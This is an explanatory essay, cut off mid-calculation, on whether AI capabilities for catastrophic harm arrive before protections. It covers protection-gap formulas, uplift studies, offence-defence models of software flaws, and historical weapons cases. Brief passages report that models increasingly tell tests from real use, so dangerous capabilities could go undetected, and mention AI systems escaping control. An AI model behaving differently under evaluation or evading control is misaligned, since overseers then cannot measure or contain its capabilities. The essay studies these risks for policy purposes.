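# Do the capabilities to cause catastrophe arrive before the capabilities to prevent it?

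## What does it mean for harm to arrive before protection?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write code and answer questions in biology can help both people who want to do harm and people whose job is to prevent it. Governments and researchers worry most about very large-scale harm, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that leaves a region without electricity. Each such harm has protections, such as vaccines, software repairs, disease monitoring and spare equipment, some already in place and some still being planned. The ability to do the harm and the protection against it need not arrive at the same time. If the harmful ability comes first, people go without adequate protection for a period, and much recent work on AI safety concerns how long that period may last.

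The same advance often gives people both the ability to cause harm and the ability to prevent it. A tool or piece of knowledge is called dual-use if people can apply it for good, for instance in medicine, and can also misuse it to cause harm. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help an owner repair them or help an intruder get in. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI systems as broadly neutral in this respect, and add that one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. The question of which side AI helps therefore needs a separate answer for each field.

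Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) frames the question as one of offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. This balance can be expressed as how much an attacker must spend to succeed against a defender who spends a given amount. The report leaves open which side gains more from AI in cyberspace. For biology, it cites one study according to which attackers already have the advantage and AI may increase it. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public open to serious harm if they wait for proof.

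The balance between attack and defence does not determine which arrives first, however. Suppose that defending against an attack costs far less than carrying it out. The balance favours the defender, yet people can suffer the attack for two years because they have not installed the defence. Establishing the order requires dates, and there are several for both attack and defence.

### The several dates of arrival

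Someone first shows that a harmful capability is possible, often in a company's own tests. Later, a state with money, specialists and large computing centres can use it, and later still, perhaps, a small group can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also distinguishes technical demonstration from operational deployment, and notes that whether a new capability shifts the balance between attacker and defender depends on practical barriers as well as technical potential. For example, a group that gets good advice on a laboratory problem still needs a laboratory.

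AI capabilities can spread quickly from states to small groups. As Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

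This spread from a first holder to many others is called diffusion. It matters for catastrophe in particular because the level of ability needed to, for example, disable a power grid stays fixed as the best models improve. A rule that covers only the best models will eventually miss weaker models that have reached that level. Nuclear weapons are different because they depend on enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that this physical bottleneck made controls at least somewhat enforceable.

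Estimates of the delay depend on what is being measured. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, describes a six-month lag between proprietary models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, so their developers cannot withdraw them. That figure measures how soon outsiders can get a comparable model, while Toner's estimate of a couple of years measures how soon it will run on cheap hardware. Because of the practical barriers, a small group may not be able to do harm until later than either figure suggests, but a theft or leak can bring the date forward. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

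A protection has to be invented, produced in quantity, and then delivered to the people or machines at risk. Its coverage is the share of them that it reaches. A vaccine that has just succeeded in a trial has a coverage of nearly zero. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, yet many systems stay unpatched for months or years, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 policy analysis. AI has so far sped up the early part of this work more than the late part. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that this and other new models helped people find more flaws, faster, but did not speed up the repairs.

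### The protection gap

The protection gap is the time between the date when an actor can use a harmful capability and the date when protection reaches a stated coverage:

G = T_P(c) − T_H(a)

Here T_H(a) is the date on which actors of class *a*, such as states or small groups, can use the harmful capability, and T_P(c) is the date on which protection covers a share *c*. Harm comes first if G is positive, and protection comes first, at least for the share *c*, if G is negative.

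The date a defence is invented is a poor guide to whether protection arrives before harm. Suppose a harmful capability is first demonstrated at month 0 and small groups gain it at month 12. Engineers invent a defence at month 3, but it doesn't reach 90% of the exposed systems until month 36. Then G = 36 − 12 = 24 months. For those two years, small groups could attack while fewer than 90% of the exposed systems were protected, even though the defence was invented before those groups gained the capability.

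The same history gives different gaps for other choices of *a* and *c*. Suppose also that a large state can use the capability from month 4, and that the defence reaches 10% of systems at month 9 and half of them at month 20. The gaps, in months, are as follows.

| Actor, and date of access | 10% coverage (month 9) | 50% coverage (month 20) | 90% coverage (month 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state (month 4) | 5 | 16 | 32 |
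| Small group (month 12) | −3 | 8 | 24 |

A gap therefore means very little unless the actor and the coverage are specified. How much coverage is enough depends on the harm. Protecting some people against a contagious disease also slows its spread to the rest, so coverage well below 100% may be enough. In a computer network, a single unprotected supplier may give attackers access to many customers, so even 90% coverage can be too low.

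A related period is Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time between when the best models first show a capability and when it is widely available. Let B be the length of that buffer in months, and D the number of months defenders need, from the same starting point, to reach coverage *c*. Then T_H(a) comes B months after the start and T_P(c) comes D months after it, so G = D − B. Defenders can shorten the gap by lengthening B or reducing D, and a deliberate policy of doing both is called differential technology development.

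The length of the gap also depends on how much warning defenders get. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says the effectiveness of society's measures depends on how much time passes between a laboratory disclosing a dangerous capability to governments and that capability spreading to malicious or irresponsible actors. If the developer in the example waits six months to disclose the capability, and installation is delayed by as much, coverage reaches 90% at month 42 and the gap grows to 30 months. A good forecast shortens the gap because defenders can begin before the capability exists. Toner recommends better forecasting for this reason, and also recommends limited delays in the spread of new capabilities. According to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, however, delay also holds back the benefits of new models, and restricted access makes developers' claims harder to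 verify.

The protection gap is distinct from a difference in speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential changes in deployed AI with the time an adequate response takes, and stresses that a shorter interval does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate or that the gap is widening. Suppose a new harmful capability appears every 6 months and each takes 18 months of work to address. If separate teams work in parallel, every capability goes unaddressed for 18 months and the delay never grows. If one team working at the same speed must handle them in turn, the first response comes 18 months after the capability it addresses, the second 30 months after, and the third 42 months after.

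### Uplift, thresholds and safeguards

Researchers cannot observe T_H(a) directly, so they infer it from tests. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system compared with the same person without it. In an uplift study, researchers give some people a model and others only a baseline, often just the internet, and compare how well they do at a task. The result depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, 33% with last year's model and 35% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over the internet but only 2 over last year's model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer of open-weight models who looks only at marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the models already available, may find every release acceptable while total risk climbs.

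Legal obstacles make it hard to test real biological weapons tasks, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as work with low-risk bacteria. This leaves a good deal of doubt about how well the results apply to the real tasks. Experts also disagree about who benefits from AI. Some think it mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient, while others think it lets novices attempt what they could not attempt before. In the formula, this is a disagreement about whose T_H(a) changes.

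Developers use capability thresholds to turn such results into decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer judges that a model changes the risk of severe harm. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models improve. These frameworks typically set thresholds and the precautions that follow from them, including safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer puts around a model). Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. But failing to rule out a capability does not show that the model has it, so the date the extra safeguards start does not establish T_H(a). That date may be too early, or it may be too late since, as Bengio and colleagues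 report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Safeguards affect the harm side of the formula. They delay T_H(a) for people who can use the model only through the developer's service, but they don't increase the coverage of vaccines or software repairs. Bernardi and colleagues doubt that safeguards are enough on their own, because some developers release models without them and small teams that hold a model's weights can often remove them cheaply.

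For protection, little is comparable to the companies' frameworks. Few bodies state in advance what share of hospitals or water companies must have a given protection before the spread of a given AI capability becomes tolerable. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts at societal resilience "uneven and largely untested", but this is only indirect support, since a measure could have a published target and still be untested. They also reproduce a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which records how prepared people think they are rather than how many systems are protected. T_P(c) is therefore often the harder date to determine, and any estimate of G is uncertain for the same reason.

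### Capability and risk

Even a well-measured positive gap does not predict disaster. Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of a harm, and people who are able to cause harm may lack the desire or the money to do it. Bernardi and colleagues trace the steps from the development of a capability through its diffusion, use and initial harm to its eventual impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails and gains access to an arms manufacturer's files, which is the initial harm. The impact comes when the criminal sells the files to a state and people die as a result.

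Society can intervene at each of the last three steps. It can discourage the attack by making it hard to carry out or by making punishment credible, which military strategists call deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Staff training and warning tools can keep the emails from working. After the break-in, false documents planted among the real ones can reduce what the buyer learns.

The same 24-month gap from before can lead to very different outcomes, depending on how often small groups attempt an attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one attempt in five succeeds while coverage is incomplete. If small groups make one attempt every ten years on average, the expected number of successes during the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they make one attempt a month, it is 24 × 0.2 = 4.8. Even 0.04 is alarming for an attack that could kill millions, so severity matters as well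 as frequency.

An AI system that escapes control could cause harm without a human attacker. For this risk, Bengio and colleagues consider the system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and whether its deployment setting gives it the opportunity to do so.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nonetheless advises governments to base security measures mainly on demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for widespread deployment, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building evaluation facilities too early. That advice seems right for evaluation, which is fairly cheap, but less obviously right for protections that cost billions and may guard against an attack nobody attempts.

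Cybersecurity in 2026 is a case of capability without matching harm, at least so far. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Attackers may have been slow to take up the tools, or victims may not have noticed the attacks yet, so the absence of an observed rise does not show that protection was in place. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose warning the article covered, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders work on live systems, where a mistake can cause the outage they are trying to prevent.

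## Why might attackers gain first, and when do defenders catch up?

Even if AI improved attack and defence at the same rate, the improvements might not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both models, equal growth on the two sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later. On this account, a technology that helps everybody normally produces a period in which attackers gain. How long that period lasts, and whether defenders gain later at all, depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

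### How the balance changes with investment

Economists describe a conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures success, such as the territory an army captures. Investment can be money or capability, such as the number of software flaws a team can find in a month. A better AI tool therefore counts as a larger investment even if budgets stay the same.

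Older definitions of the offence-defence balance used a single ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote one by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which the balance is 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million. They object that this assumes the ratio stays the same as spending grows, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. A wall along half of a border does little good because an invader can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may stop the invasion. In that case, doubling both countries' budgets would help the defender.

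They propose two measures that can vary with the level of investment. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the attacker's expected success as both sides invest more in a fixed ratio. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that lets the attacker expect a given result. A higher value of either means an easier attack.

In the invasion model, the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. The attacker needs a local advantage in numbers to break through, but crowding limits how many troops can usefully fight at one point. Garfinkel and Dafoe give an example with ten possible points of attack and a required advantage of two to one. If one unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at one point, then by their formula 0.8 units get through when each side has one unit, 1.2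 when each has two, and 0.8 again when each has four. When each side has five, none get through, because the defender can place half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot bring more than twice that to any of them.

The cyberattack model concerns zero-days, flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. With N flaws in total, and effort measured in expected discoveries, the attacker can expect to hold this many:

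E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

The formula applies until one side has found everything. The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D)/N is the share of them that the defender has missed. In a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, and if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again. An attack also takes more effort as the defender finds more flaws. An attacker can expect one zero-day for 2 units of effort when the defender has found 50 flaws, which is 1/25 of the effort the defender has used, but needs 100 units when the defender has found 99.

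The model also explains an older argument. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders seldom find the same flaws as attackers, so extra searching by defenders achieves little. In the model, this is true when defenders have put in little effort, since a defender who has found 10 of 100 flaws makes only one in ten of the attacker's discoveries useless, but it stops being true as the defender gets close to finding all 100.

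Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this rise and fall. First, an attack on any fully protected point must fail. Second, at some level of investment, defenders must be able to protect every point fully. Third, at a lower level of investment, attackers must be able to exploit at least one point that defenders have left weak. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it succeeds at one or more points.

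Missile defence probably breaks the second of these. In a standard model, a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If interceptors succeed 80% of the time and half of the surviving missiles hit the ship, it can expect one hit when each side fires ten and ten hits when each side fires a hundred. Defenders could reverse this trend only by surrounding the ship with a virtual wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might reverse it, since they can hover and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result does not show which side gains in biology.

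### What the result assumes

The cyberattack model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing the first two assumptions does not change the basic pattern. Relaxing the first may even help defenders, because if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, and a flaw the defender also knows about is no longer a zero-day.

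The assumption that the stock of flaws is fixed is harder to justify. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws Claude Mythos Preview had identified. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders can finally find them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that until then the industry had "largely fought security to a draw". Mozilla is describing the later phase of the model. But Firefox is a favourable case because its own maker scrutinises it constantly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to leave defenders with more, and more complex, software to protect. Each new program brings new flaws, and defenders' share of discoveries can fall even while the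 number they find rises.

The result also requires defenders to invest as attackers do, which is doubtful for the organisations that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge". The paper starts from the finding that there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. If so, AI could increase attacks by expanding attackers' capacity, even if no one discovers a new flaw.

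Finally, the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone still has to write, test and install a patch. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

### A simplified model of finding and fixing

A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on that condition. It is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own, though it reproduces their result for equal effort if defenders fix everything they find. Suppose that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and that defenders fix a share *f* of what they find. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it, which has probability *p*, and if defenders have not both found and fixed it, which has probability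 1 − *fp*. The share of all flaws open to attack is therefore

p(1 − fp)

Better AI raises *p* for both sides. The table gives the share open to attack.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defenders fix all they find (f = 1) | Fix 80% | Fix 50% | Fix 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 21% | 23% | 26% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| 70% | 21% | 31% | 46% | 60% |
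| 90% | 9% | 25% | 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The share of flaws left open to attackers peaks at 1/(4*f*) when *p* = 1/(2*f*), where *p* is the fraction of flaws each side finds and *f* is the fraction of their own finds that defenders fix. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the share peaks at 25% when each side finds half of the flaws, and falls to 9% when each finds 90%. If they fix 80%, it peaks later, at about 31% when *p* = 62.5%, and then falls only to 20%. If they fix half or less, it never falls. Once both sides find every flaw, the share left open is 1 − *f*, and better searching cannot reduce it further.

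If attackers and defenders each find 90% of flaws, and defenders fix half of the ones they find, about 50% of all flaws are open to attack. That figure barely changes if both sides find every flaw, but it falls to about 25% if they still find 90% and defenders fix 80% of the ones they find. In this model, whether defence catches up depends far more on fixing flaws than on finding them.

The share of flaws fixed, *f*, has to count only fixes made on the machines in question before attackers get to them. If a software company repairs every flaw it learns of but a hospital installs only half of the repairs in time, *f* is 0.5 for that hospital. Inventing a protection differs from reaching a given level of coverage in the same way.

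Suppose that *p* starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points a year, an invented pace. With perfect repair, exposure starts at 9%, peaks after four years and is back at 9% after eight. If AI progressed twice as fast, the period of higher exposure would last four years instead of eight. This is one argument for faster progress on both sides, if repair keeps up. But if defenders fix only 80%, exposure never returns to its starting level, however fast AI progresses.

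Holding *f* constant is also optimistic. Suppose defenders have the staff to fix at most 30% of all flaws. When each side finds 30%, defenders fix everything they find and 21% of flaws are open. When each side finds 60%, defenders can fix only half of what they find, and 42% are open. At 90%, they can fix a third, and 63% are open. Better finding on both sides then helps only the attackers. This version is worth taking seriously because Aspen Digital found that new models have sped up discovery but not repair. Lohn similarly notes that patches have historically taken much longer to install than to write, and sees more promise in AI that tests updates than in AI that writes them. Attackers may have an advantage here because checking that an attack works can be easier than checking that a repair breaks nothing.

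If both sides use the same tool and find exactly the same flaws, the share open to attack becomes *p*(1 − *f*). With 80% repair and *p* at 50%, that is 10% instead of 30%. The share still ends at 20% once both sides find everything, so overlap lowers exposure along the way but doesn't change the final level.

A falling share of open flaws does not guarantee safety, either. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, each open or closed independently of the rest, and an attacker needs only one open flaw. If 25% of flaws are open on average, the chance that at least one is open is 99.7%. Cutting the average to 9% lowers that chance only to about 85%. Layers of defence help because an attacker must get through all of them. If an attack needs three particular flaws, each with a 25% chance of being open, all three are open less than 2% of the time.

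### When new flaws keep arriving

These models don't include time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds it by treating flaws as a queue. New flaws appear at a steady average rate, defenders discover each after a random delay, and discovered flaws wait in line for repair. Each open flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers.

If the number of attackers per flaw can grow exponentially, the expected number of successful attacks on a flaw stays finite only if the defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity (the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive) both exceed the attackers' growth rate. Otherwise the average becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract so many attacks that they dominate it. In a second version of the model, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the total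 stays finite.

The model also shows how to divide a fixed amount of defensive effort: the discovery rate should equal the spare repair capacity, which is what remains after repairing new flaws as they arrive. If the discovery and repair rates can add up to 10 a week and 4 new flaws arrive each week, the best split is a discovery rate of 3 and a repair rate of 7. Repair gets the larger share because 4 of the 7 weekly repairs go to keeping up with new flaws.

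Discovery can still be the weak point. In a numerical example, Cosandal and colleagues multiplied offensive and defensive capabilities by the same factor. Repair stayed fast enough, but the attackers' growth overtook discovery, and the expected number of attacks became unbounded. An earlier model, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), gave a different result. In it, a fourfold speed-up on both sides left the average number of open flaws unchanged, while a speed-up for attackers alone raised it substantially. The two results are compatible. Multiplying every rate in either model by four would only make everything happen four times as fast, so equal amplification can do harm only if some of the rates lag behind. On the defenders' side, human approval, testing and scheduled downtime are obvious candidates.

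### Holes and forgeries

Many attacks do not involve finding software flaws. In an unfinished draft, Cunningham sketches four kinds of contest and asks who gains in each if AI helps both sides. Cunningham calls the theory "very loose".

Two of them concern holes. If defenders can plug a hole once they find it, better searching favours them, because the holes eventually run out. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's later phase, and there is some precedent for it. Anthropic observes that most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, even though people feared the opposite when automated flaw-finding first came into wide use. Better searching favours attackers when defenders can only watch a hole, because each discovery adds another place to guard and attention is limited. The team in the example above that can fix only 30% of flaws is in a similar position, so a contest in which defenders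 seem able to plug holes may become one in which they can only watch them if repair staff run short.

The other two concern forgery, where the attacker presents something and the defender has to judge it. In one, the defender can directly check the quality that matters, as a buyer might inspect a bale of wool. Better tools then favour the defender, since someone with a perfect test can't be fooled. In the other, the defender wants to know a fact that the object itself does not contain, such as whether a letter came from the person who signed it. Cunningham expects AI to favour the forger here, because a forger with a perfect detector of suspicious features can keep revising until none are left and the defender can't tell the copy from the original.

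Cunningham guesses that AI will help defenders against server break-ins and flaws in open-source software, and help attackers with targeted deceptive emails, deepfakes and assassination by drone. The table has a question mark for battle robots. These predictions come from simple reasoning, not data, but they can explain why AI might help defenders in one part of cybersecurity and attackers in another. They also suggest where to look for a remedy. If an email's text can no longer show who wrote it, defenders can require something a forger cannot imitate, such as a cryptographic signature or a phone call to a known number, so that they can again check the sender directly.

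A note in the draft adds that fast technological change favours offence, but the draft does not argue for this. The claim fits the models above, in which attackers do best before defenders have had time to cover everything.

### Is there one balance to measure?

Some critics doubt that a whole field has an offence-defence balance. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict. Lohn then considered how AI might change each and listed 44 effects, many of which work in opposite directions. For example, AI could replace the employees whom attackers now trick, but people might then lose the skill to run a plant by hand after an attack.

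The balance between offence and defence is hard to define because it can refer to costs, to the damage attackers do, to how far they can coerce others, or to the inconvenience of staying secure. These can move in opposite directions. For example, a small country might gain influence by threatening a rival's many digital targets even as the number of actual attacks falls. Even cost alone is hard to measure, since estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask how AI will change the current situation.

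This is a fair objection to statements such as "AI favours defence in cyberspace", but a weaker one to the formal theory. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and say that it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than of "the" balance. Their result about zero-days covers one narrow contest, so it could be correct even if no generalisation about cyber conflict is. Claims about the protection gap should be equally specific about what they cover.

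### Does better defence mean less conflict?

Another objection is that cheaper defence does not by itself bring peace. The blog The Course Correct argues this in an essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, using the example of two rival countries, either of which might attack. The first would have to spend three times as much to invade the second as the second would spend on defence. The second could invade the first for a sixth of what the first would need to spend on defence. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and a result below one means that attack has the advantage overall. Both countries then have a reason to strike first, even though the second has an excellent defence.

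In the same essay, the first country fortifies its borders until its defence costs no more than the second country's attack. The combined ratio rises to 3, which favours defence. But a third country holds a biological weapon that it has never used because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The new border defences reduce that danger, which makes an attack more attractive. This invented and rather contrived case shows that a protection can improve one relationship and worsen another. Anti-missile systems, which the essay calls potentially "incredibly destabilising", have raised the same worry in practice.

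In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) question the assumption that an offensive advantage is always worse. Van Evera (1998) set out the classic view that war becomes very likely when conquest is easy. In the model built by Bressler and his colleagues, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a modest army is enough to deter an invasion. They do worst when neither offence nor defence has a strong advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and wars drag on. A strong advantage for offence ranks between the two, because wars are more likely but smaller and quicker.

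In the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate. If neither offence nor defence has the advantage, half of all operations end in stalemate and a war takes two operations on average. If offence has a tenfold advantage, the chance of stalemate drops to one in eleven and the average to 1.1 operations. An improvement in defence that stops halfway could therefore leave both states worse off than before.

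This ranking does not carry over to most of the harms people fear from AI. Strong offence comes second in the model because the winner absorbs the loser and neither has to arm again. An engineered epidemic or a long power cut brings no such benefit. Bressler and colleagues also caution that their ranking holds only if victory is worth the losses of war. If it isn't, no country gains by attacking, whatever the balance between offence and defence. They suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position, and that this could remain true even if AI-enabled weapons favour offence. Their model leaves out accidental nuclear war and the harm a nuclear conflict would do to other countries.

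The value of defensive technology depends heavily on whether the attacker is a state that weighs the consequences and fears its rivals. Between states, a new defence can provoke an arms build-up or a first strike, and alliances may do more for peace than technology. When the attacker is a lone terrorist, it is clear who is defending, and even The Course Correct counts careful work on defensive technology as an important part of protection against catastrophe. Such work can also be worthwhile without deterring an attack, since a vaccine that reaches people in time still protects them.

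## What does the history of weapons and countermeasures show?

Models of attack and defence can predict that attackers will gain for a time, but estimating how long requires real dates. For six cases involving older weapons and diseases, the table shows when the first harmful use occurred, when the first effective countermeasure appeared, and when that countermeasure had reached most of the people or machines at risk. Slammer and WannaCry were worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

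| Case | First harmful use | First working countermeasure | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | April 1915 | December 1915 (improved British helmet) | During 1916, until a new gas appeared in July 1917 |
| Bombers over Britain | 1915 | 1935 (radar) | 1940, in daytime |
| Nuclear weapons | August 1945 | None shown to work against a realistic missile attack | None |
| Smallpox | Antiquity | 1796 (vaccine) | 1980 (eradication) |
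| Slammer | January 2003 | July 2002 (patch) | After the outbreak |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | March 2017 (patch) | After the outbreak |

For the three kinds of weapon, the gap between the harm and widespread protection against it ranges from about a year for gas to more than eighty years so far for nuclear weapons. For smallpox, it was thousands of years. Several of the dates are debatable, and choosing different ones can change which came first.

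### Gas masks

On 22 April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium released a cloud of poison gas over soldiers who had no protection against it. France and Germany had already tried irritant gases with little effect, so 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* counts Ypres as the war's first successful gas attack. But Germany could not exploit the surprise. According to the Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015), Canadian and British troops closed the gap in the line and stopped the advance.

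Some protection against gas existed before the 1915 attack. Some industrial workers wore treated pads over their mouths, and fire brigades had respirator helmets. But hardly any soldiers had either, and according to Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915*, most of the German troops apparently had neither.

Britain responded quickly, but its first respirators did not work well enough. Volunteers made more than a million of them from a navy pattern, and the army sent them out in late April. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* explains that the simple design could protect against a short exposure to thin gas but not through a long battle, and that it left the eyes uncovered. A better helmet reached British soldiers at Ypres by December, and several armies issued improved masks through 1916.

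The protection gap for gas therefore lasted days, eight months or more than a year, depending on how good a mask has to be before it counts. For the same reason, figures for how many people had masks can mislead, because they can include masks that didn't work. The gap reopened in July 1917, when Germany introduced a gas that injured the skin as well as the lungs, so a mask alone no longer gave enough protection. Gas killed or wounded an estimated 496,000 people from France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the countries with the most dependable records.

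### Radar

Britain's existing defence against bombers stopped working as bombers got faster. In 1918 London's defenders could send up fighters when enemy aircraft crossed the coast, with some hope of catching them. By the early 1930s bombers flew twice as fast, so the fighters had to take off while the enemy was still well out to sea, and nobody had a reliable way to detect aircraft at that distance. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the Second World War, describes disappointing experiments with huge concrete mirrors that focused the sound of engines. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". An exercise two years later seemed to prove him right. Penley's *Early Radar History* reports that well over half of the bombers reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew the routes and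 targets in advance.

British radar began with a question about a weapon. In January 1935 an Air Ministry official asked the scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could damage an aircraft or harm its crew. Watson-Watt answered that they could not, but that they might reveal an aircraft's position. On 26 February he and his colleagues detected radio echoes from an aircraft up to eight miles away, and by July they could detect one at twenty-five miles.

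Building the stations took much longer than proving the idea. In 1935 the government approved five, for completion within six months, but by the summer of 1937 only one worked satisfactorily. The Air Ministry calculated that if it waited for all five before starting on the other fifteen, the chain would certainly not be ready before the spring of 1940. It ordered the whole chain at once, and the stations were ready when heavy air attacks on Britain began, 66 months after Watson-Watt's discovery.

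Other parts of the defence were in a worse state. In 1936 Britain had about 60 usable anti-aircraft guns and 120 searchlights, or about 10% of the 608 guns and 5% of the 2,547 searchlights required under a review that year. This was eighteen years after the air raids of the First World War and four years before the next ones. Equipment against night bombers arrived too late to help much when Britain most needed it. The official history defends the decision to put daytime warning first, arguing that there were too few trained specialists to develop everything at once and that Britain would otherwise have lost the Battle of Britain.

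The RAF Museum's *RADAR* is more cautious about how decisive radar was. It agrees that radar spared exhausted crews from constant patrols, but asks whether Britain won because of radar or because Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, failed to see its importance. Even when a defence is in place, its success can depend partly on the enemy's mistakes.

Britain gained widespread protection against air raids about twenty-five years after the first deadly raids in 1915. Its daytime protection was ready only just before the mass raids of 1940, so the length of the gap between threat and defence depends on which raids count as the start of the threat.

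### Missile defence

The United States used nuclear weapons against two Japanese cities in August 1945 and has worked on defences against ballistic missiles since 1957. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost of this work at about $400 billion in 2020 dollars. It finds that none of the resulting systems has proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

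The best-known attempt began in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan proposed to make such missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative had cost more than $60 billion by the end of the century, according to the Center for History and New Media. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints a 1993 article in which two former directors of the programme, Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, set out the benefits of what was then a $30 billion investment. However, early 1980s interest in destroying missiles while their engines were still burning did not lead to an effective system, and the American Physical Society thinks the practical obstacles are still severe.

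The system that now protects the continental United States has 44 interceptors, which try to hit warheads in space. In tests since 1999 they have destroyed their targets 11 times out of 20, or 55% of the time, under conditions that the testers scripted in advance. A rough calculation shows what that rate would mean in an attack. Suppose ten warheads arrive, the defenders fire four interceptors at each, and every interceptor has an independent 55% chance of success. The chance of stopping all ten is

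(1 − 0.45⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 66%

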